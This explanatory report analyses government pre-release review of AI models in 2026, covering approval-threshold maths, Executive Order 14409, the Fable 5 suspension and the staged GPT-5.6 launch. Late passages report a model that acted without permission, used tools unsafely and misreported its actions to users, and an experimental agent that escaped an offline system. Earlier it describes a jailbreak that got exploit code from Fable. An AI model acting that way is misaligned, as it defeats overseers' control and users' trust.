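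### The hundred products again

The earlier example with 100 drugs shows how the best policy changes as mistaken approvals become more harmful. As before, 40 products have a 90% chance of being good, 30 have a 70% chance and 30 have a 20% chance. Each good product released brings a gain of 1, and each bad one does harm of a, which was originally 1. The last three columns give each policy's net gain.

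| Harm from a bad product (a) | Approval threshold | Release the strongest 40 | Release the strongest 70 | Release all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 | 44 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | −85 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −4 | −73 | −307 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | −3,964 | −12,943 | −36,937 |

A reviewer who releases only the strongest 40 is too strict when a is 1 but right when a is 4. When a is 10, even the strongest products are not quite good enough, so refusing everything is better than any policy in the table.

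Better testing also becomes more valuable as a rises. A perfect test would let the reviewer release all 63 good products and no bad ones, for a gain of 63. That is 19 more than the best policy without the test when a is 1, 43 more when a is 4, and 63 more when a is 10. The AI Now Institute's argument for making companies produce evidence is therefore strongest for the most dangerous products.

A catastrophe would do far more harm but is presumably far less likely. Suppose 100 models each bring 1 unit of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 1 million units of harm. If each model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected harm is 0.1 units per model, and releasing all 100 brings an expected net benefit of 90 units. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 units per model, and releasing them all brings an expected net loss of 900 units.

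Experience would hardly help a reviewer tell these cases apart. Even at the higher risk, there is a 99.9% chance that all 100 releases pass without a catastrophe. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 patients. Nobody can release the same model that many times to measure its risk.

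This could reverse the incentives that critics see at the FDA. In this example, a reviewer would be right to refuse models with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but would almost always appear to have blocked good products needlessly, while a reviewer who approved them would almost always appear to have been right.

Small probabilities matter this much only because the assumed harm is a million times the benefit. Anyone can justify a ban by assuming a larger harm, or a release by assuming a larger benefit. Bostrom's simple model fits the same formula with a = 40 years and b = 1,360 years, which gives an approval threshold of 2.9%.

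Counting future people has the opposite effect. Suppose extinction would also destroy 10,000 years of future life for each person now alive, or about a trillion lives of 80 years. If humanity would otherwise survive with or without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 12%. Whom to count therefore matters more than most of the technical assumptions.

### The missing measurements

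Isakov and colleagues could estimate a and b for drugs from health statistics, but researchers have no comparable figures for AI models.

They do not know how much a typical new model benefits people compared with the one it replaces, how well tests before release predict harm afterwards, or how much safer a model becomes for each month its maker waits. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year because no measurement narrows the range.

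Some of these gaps could be filled. A company could give randomly chosen customers a new model a few months early and compare their results with everyone else's. Regulators could collect reports of harm, although the Vioxx case showed how badly voluntary reports can undercount it. Neither method would reveal the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a reviewer would have to rely on judgment to estimate it.

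## Reviewing AI models before release

In pre-release review, a government or other outside body examines an AI model before the public can use it. When Kevin Hassett suggested in May 2026 that the government might treat AI models like drugs, no federal agency had the power to approve or refuse them. Within two months, officials had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit the launch of a third, although Congress had still not given anyone that power. These cases are the best evidence so far of how American officials behave when they can hold a model back, and they give an early idea of how pre-release review works without an agency like the FDA.

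### An order that stopped short of licensing

Hassett was talking about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find weaknesses in business and government software. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the White House was studying an order that would give companies a clear road map for releasing such models.

A draft executive order that leaked on 22 May gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Industry representatives argued that such a long review would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). President Trump postponed the signing because he worried that the policy could hold back American technology (AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026)). The objectors included David Sacks, an investor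 who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period to 30 days, PPC Land (2026) reported.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a company ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using secret tests of how well the model can attack computer systems. If the model is covered, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public may wait longer, since this release is limited to those partners.

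All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

Hassett had compared the plan to drug approval, but officials following the order look only at whether a model could help someone break into computers. Nobody has to weigh that danger against the model's potential benefits. Tech Policy Press objected that a secret examination by the NSA is not a safety review and only gives one country's intelligence services access to a model before anyone else. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for those services not to have early access.

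The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out more practical gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the review could be too short to find the risks, and the order provided no new money. Collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

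Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed an export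 licence to provide either model to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored public access the next day, which is probably why some writers say the suspension lasted 18 days and others say 19.

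Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. Its staff found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model they tried could write the same attack code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests from programmers. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

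If Anthropic is right that Fable gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the withdrawal was a mistaken refusal. But the company had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country, but according to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the order.

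### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. The government had never asked an American company to do this before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

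OpenAI complied, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted." On that account, the companies alone decide when to release their models. An official who takes this position cannot be blamed for a mistaken approval or a mistaken refusal, because officially the government made no decision.

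### A framework that the public cannot read

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to settle the details of the review. Days before the deadline, it was still unclear how the process would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). They discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

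Outsiders know about Trump's new AI rules only from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), drawing on Axios's reporting, describes a 30-day review during which the company must also limit its own employees' use of the new model. The review reportedly covers advanced models that companies keep on their own computers but exempts open models, whose release is the hardest to reverse because anyone can download them.

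Secrecy may also help the largest companies. They have read the rules, while most open-source developers have not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the White House has released it, and the review still appears to be voluntary.

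On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate one-page accord on controls inside the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January. None of this requires a company to wait for the government before releasing a model.

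### Whether the delays show caution bias

The idea of a caution bias is awkward to apply to the events of June, because Congress had not delegated this decision to anyone. One can still ask why officials held the models back and whether those reasons would lead them to do it too often.

Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped to write the administration's AI strategy, blamed the lack of a standard. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argued that officials themselves did not know what would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. Whenever a company asked to release one, they would therefore say no, and they would go on saying no until they had a standard that made them feel the models were safe. (Ball opens the essay with a note that it does not give OpenAI's views, which suggests a connection with one of the companies affected.)

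The argument fits what is known about blame. If a drug does harm after passing two good trials, the official who approved it can point to the trials. Without such a standard, the official would have only a personal judgment to defend, so refusing approval is safer for the official.

But Ball's prediction was too pessimistic. Within a few weeks, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public, though nobody had published a standard. Officials may have been using a private one, or the companies may have kept pressing until officials gave in. The argument still holds in a weaker form, in which officials refuse at first and the final decision depends on negotiation.

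The government also had a serious security case. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials feared foreign armed forces or spies, including those of Russia and China, could use the models to find weaknesses in software. They wanted American intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile users got access to GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). A short delay can help because it gives engineers time to repair the flaws that a new model finds. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Ball calls the government's concerns legitimate.

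This case is stronger for GPT-5.6 than for Fable. Officials limited GPT-5.6 before its public release and let some companies use it in the meantime. In OpenAI's tests, the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete attack without help, and officials could reasonably want to check that result. They cut off all Fable users, including those using it to defend their systems, over a technique that seems to have worked on older models too.

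Politics is another possible explanation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models. One senior defence official called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain everything, because officials did not leave OpenAI alone either. They treated OpenAI more gently, but that proves little because it had not yet released its model. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce", which sounds more like a political settlement than a finding about safety.

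Company lobbying shortened the planned review from 90 days to 30, but a report from one company also led officials to shut down another's product. Officials may have acted because, once Jassy had warned Bessent, they would have been on record as ignoring the warning if they did nothing and an attack followed. This motive is a guess, but Leaver's model of regulators who avoid complaints would predict it.

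Fear of blame could also explain why the shutdown was short. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Unlike most patients who go without a refused drug, these people knew what they had lost.

These events are better evidence of a bad procedure than of a lasting bias toward caution. The same administration later shortened its review and reportedly exempted open models, which an agency preoccupied with avoiding mistaken approvals would be unlikely to do.

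### What the delays cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the financial cost. Ball says it could be large because a company recovers much of the expense of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay uses up about 11% of it and a 19-day shutdown about 16%. The lost income would be smaller if rivals faced similar delays or if customers paid for the company's older models instead.

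Other harms are even harder to measure. Businesses that relied on Fable discovered without warning that the government could switch it off. Rasser fears that such surprises push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Ball adds that a delay can also slow safety work, because companies need many real users to learn which safeguards block too much.

### Who would decide, and what they would be blamed for

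A company can refuse to release its own model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety team found that the model sometimes carried on without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes these tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that there was always a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

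A company loses sales when it decides not to release a model, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it releases a dangerous one, so it is normally likely to favour release. The Astra decision shows that a company can resist this bias, but OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Eight days earlier, one of its experimental agents had got onto the internet from a system meant to be offline, and the company had then paused work with its most powerful models. It is also unclear who inside OpenAI made the decision, so the case doesn't show whether the safety staff could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

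Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours a review body funded by the industry. Such a body could afford to hire people who understand the models. But the companies funding it would notice every delay, and the public would have little influence over it, so it would probably lean towards approval unless its members feared that one company's accident would lead to strict laws for all of them. The September accord has a similar problem, because its signatories did not settle who would choose the auditors, and a company that picks its own auditor can replace a strict one.

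Amodei wants a federal agency to review AI models before release. Even while its models were offline, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials at such an agency would face congressional hearings after an accident, as FDA officials do. They would also hear from some of the richest companies in the world whenever they delayed a model, so their position would resemble the FDA's when it refused RP1 more than the FDA's in 1974.

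In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for AI models to be approved the way the FDA approves drugs. This puts the burden of proof on the company, and an official who is unsure can keep a model off the market just by waiting. It pushes officials towards caution more than any of the other designs, which is an advantage only where wrongly approving a model would be far worse than wrongly refusing one.

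The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but argues that the White House's informal version is worse. The FDA must at least give technical reasons and work within limits set by Congress, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato wants a law that confines any review to significant risks, requires the government to publish its reasons and lets companies appeal. Officials would then have to defend each refusal in public but might never have to defend an approval. This could make them favour release, which may be part of the proposal's appeal to a libertarian institute.

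Rasser's plan is the most detailed. Congress would create an agency whose leaders serve fixed terms and whose budget is protected, with CAISI supplying the technical staff. The agency would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to examine a threat and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless it justified the order in writing within 30 days.

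Under this plan, the agency might have learned within three days that other models could do what Fable had done, and asked Anthropic for a fix instead of a shutdown. But a temporary order could still last 30 days, longer than the actual shutdown did, so the benefit would come more from milder remedies than from speed.

### Borrowing the FDA's remedies

Deadlines would need a clear starting point. The executive order sets a period of "up to 30 days", but after the GPT-5.6 episode outsiders could not tell when the period had started, what justified an extension or what happened at the end. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposes that a company be free to release its model when the deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. American drug law worked in much the same way before 1962.

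If models were released automatically when a review deadline passed, overworked reviewers might fail to stop a dangerous model in time, or might reject a model on the last day just to protect themselves, as the FDA may have done with some drugs. Companies could also submit an early version and keep changing it, so the review period should start only when reviewers have the final model with its safeguards. Automatic release makes the least sense for open models.

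Paying for more reviewers would help with the shortage of expertise. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience building advanced models. He says officials hired a head for CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired that person within days. He also says the centre's staff were under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. If six companies each released a major model every three months and each review took 30 days, only about two models would be under review at any time. But each review would need people whom the companies are also trying to hire.

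Fees could cover the reviewers' salaries, as they do at the FDA, but having so few companies paying them would be risky. If six companies shared the cost equally, the reviewers would know that they would lose a sixth of their budget if one stopped developing advanced models. Anthropic has offered government testers computing power and help from its staff, which is useful but makes the testers depend on the company they are testing. Congress could avoid some of this dependence by setting the fees in law and collecting them whatever the reviewers decide.

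Provisional release already exists in a rough form, since GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies first. To work like accelerated approval, it would need a question for the company to answer during the trial period and a deadline for answering it. Drug companies have often been slow to finish confirmatory trials once they could sell the drug. An AI company limited to about 20 customers has an incentive to finish quickly, because it cannot reach the rest of its market until the trial is over.

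Trusted partners can show whether a model is useful and whether its safeguards get in the way, but they are not the people officials worry about, and they will reveal little about what a determined criminal could do with it. Early access is also valuable, so the power to grant it invites favouritism. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations by August and found no published criteria for joining them. If the trial period drags on, smaller firms and independent researchers will be left out.

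AI is easier to monitor after release than drugs in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, though this reduces their privacy, and it invites outside researchers to report new ones. But there has been no agreement on how to judge the seriousness of a given jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

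A scale like this would let officials match the remedy to the problem. Rasser would require only a repair and some monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and would reserve restrictions for worse ones. The scheme could still fail if companies hid what they found. After June they have more reason to do so, because a report to the government led to a worldwide shutdown. A legal duty to report would help, but no company can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded.

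Published reasons would probably have made the most difference in June. Outsiders could use the FDA's letters on RP1 and ivonescimab to argue about comparison groups and Chinese patients, but critics of the letter to Anthropic had almost nothing to examine. Reasons could also help attackers, which is the usual objection to publishing them, and a full description of the Amazon technique might have done so. But export officials have long published the thresholds for controlled products, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their methods of assessment secret. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI by publishing a list of the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests for them secret.

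A public threshold has to measure the right thing. Earlier rules and bills used the amount of computation used in training, typically 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁵ in the European Union. A company can calculate this in advance, but it can also stay below the threshold by using more efficient methods, or make a finished model more dangerous through further training that takes little computation. Thresholds based on abilities avoid this problem, but it is harder to predict before training ends whether a model will cross them.

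Officials could also publish reasons too vague to be useful, or black out the parts that matter. De Mooy would therefore add a right of appeal to another government body and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. With a public record of officials' reasons and decisions, outsiders could check whether the weaknesses that officials feared turned up in later attacks, and whether models released elsewhere with the same abilities did any harm. So far the government has moved toward publishing less. Days after Trump signed the order, it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.
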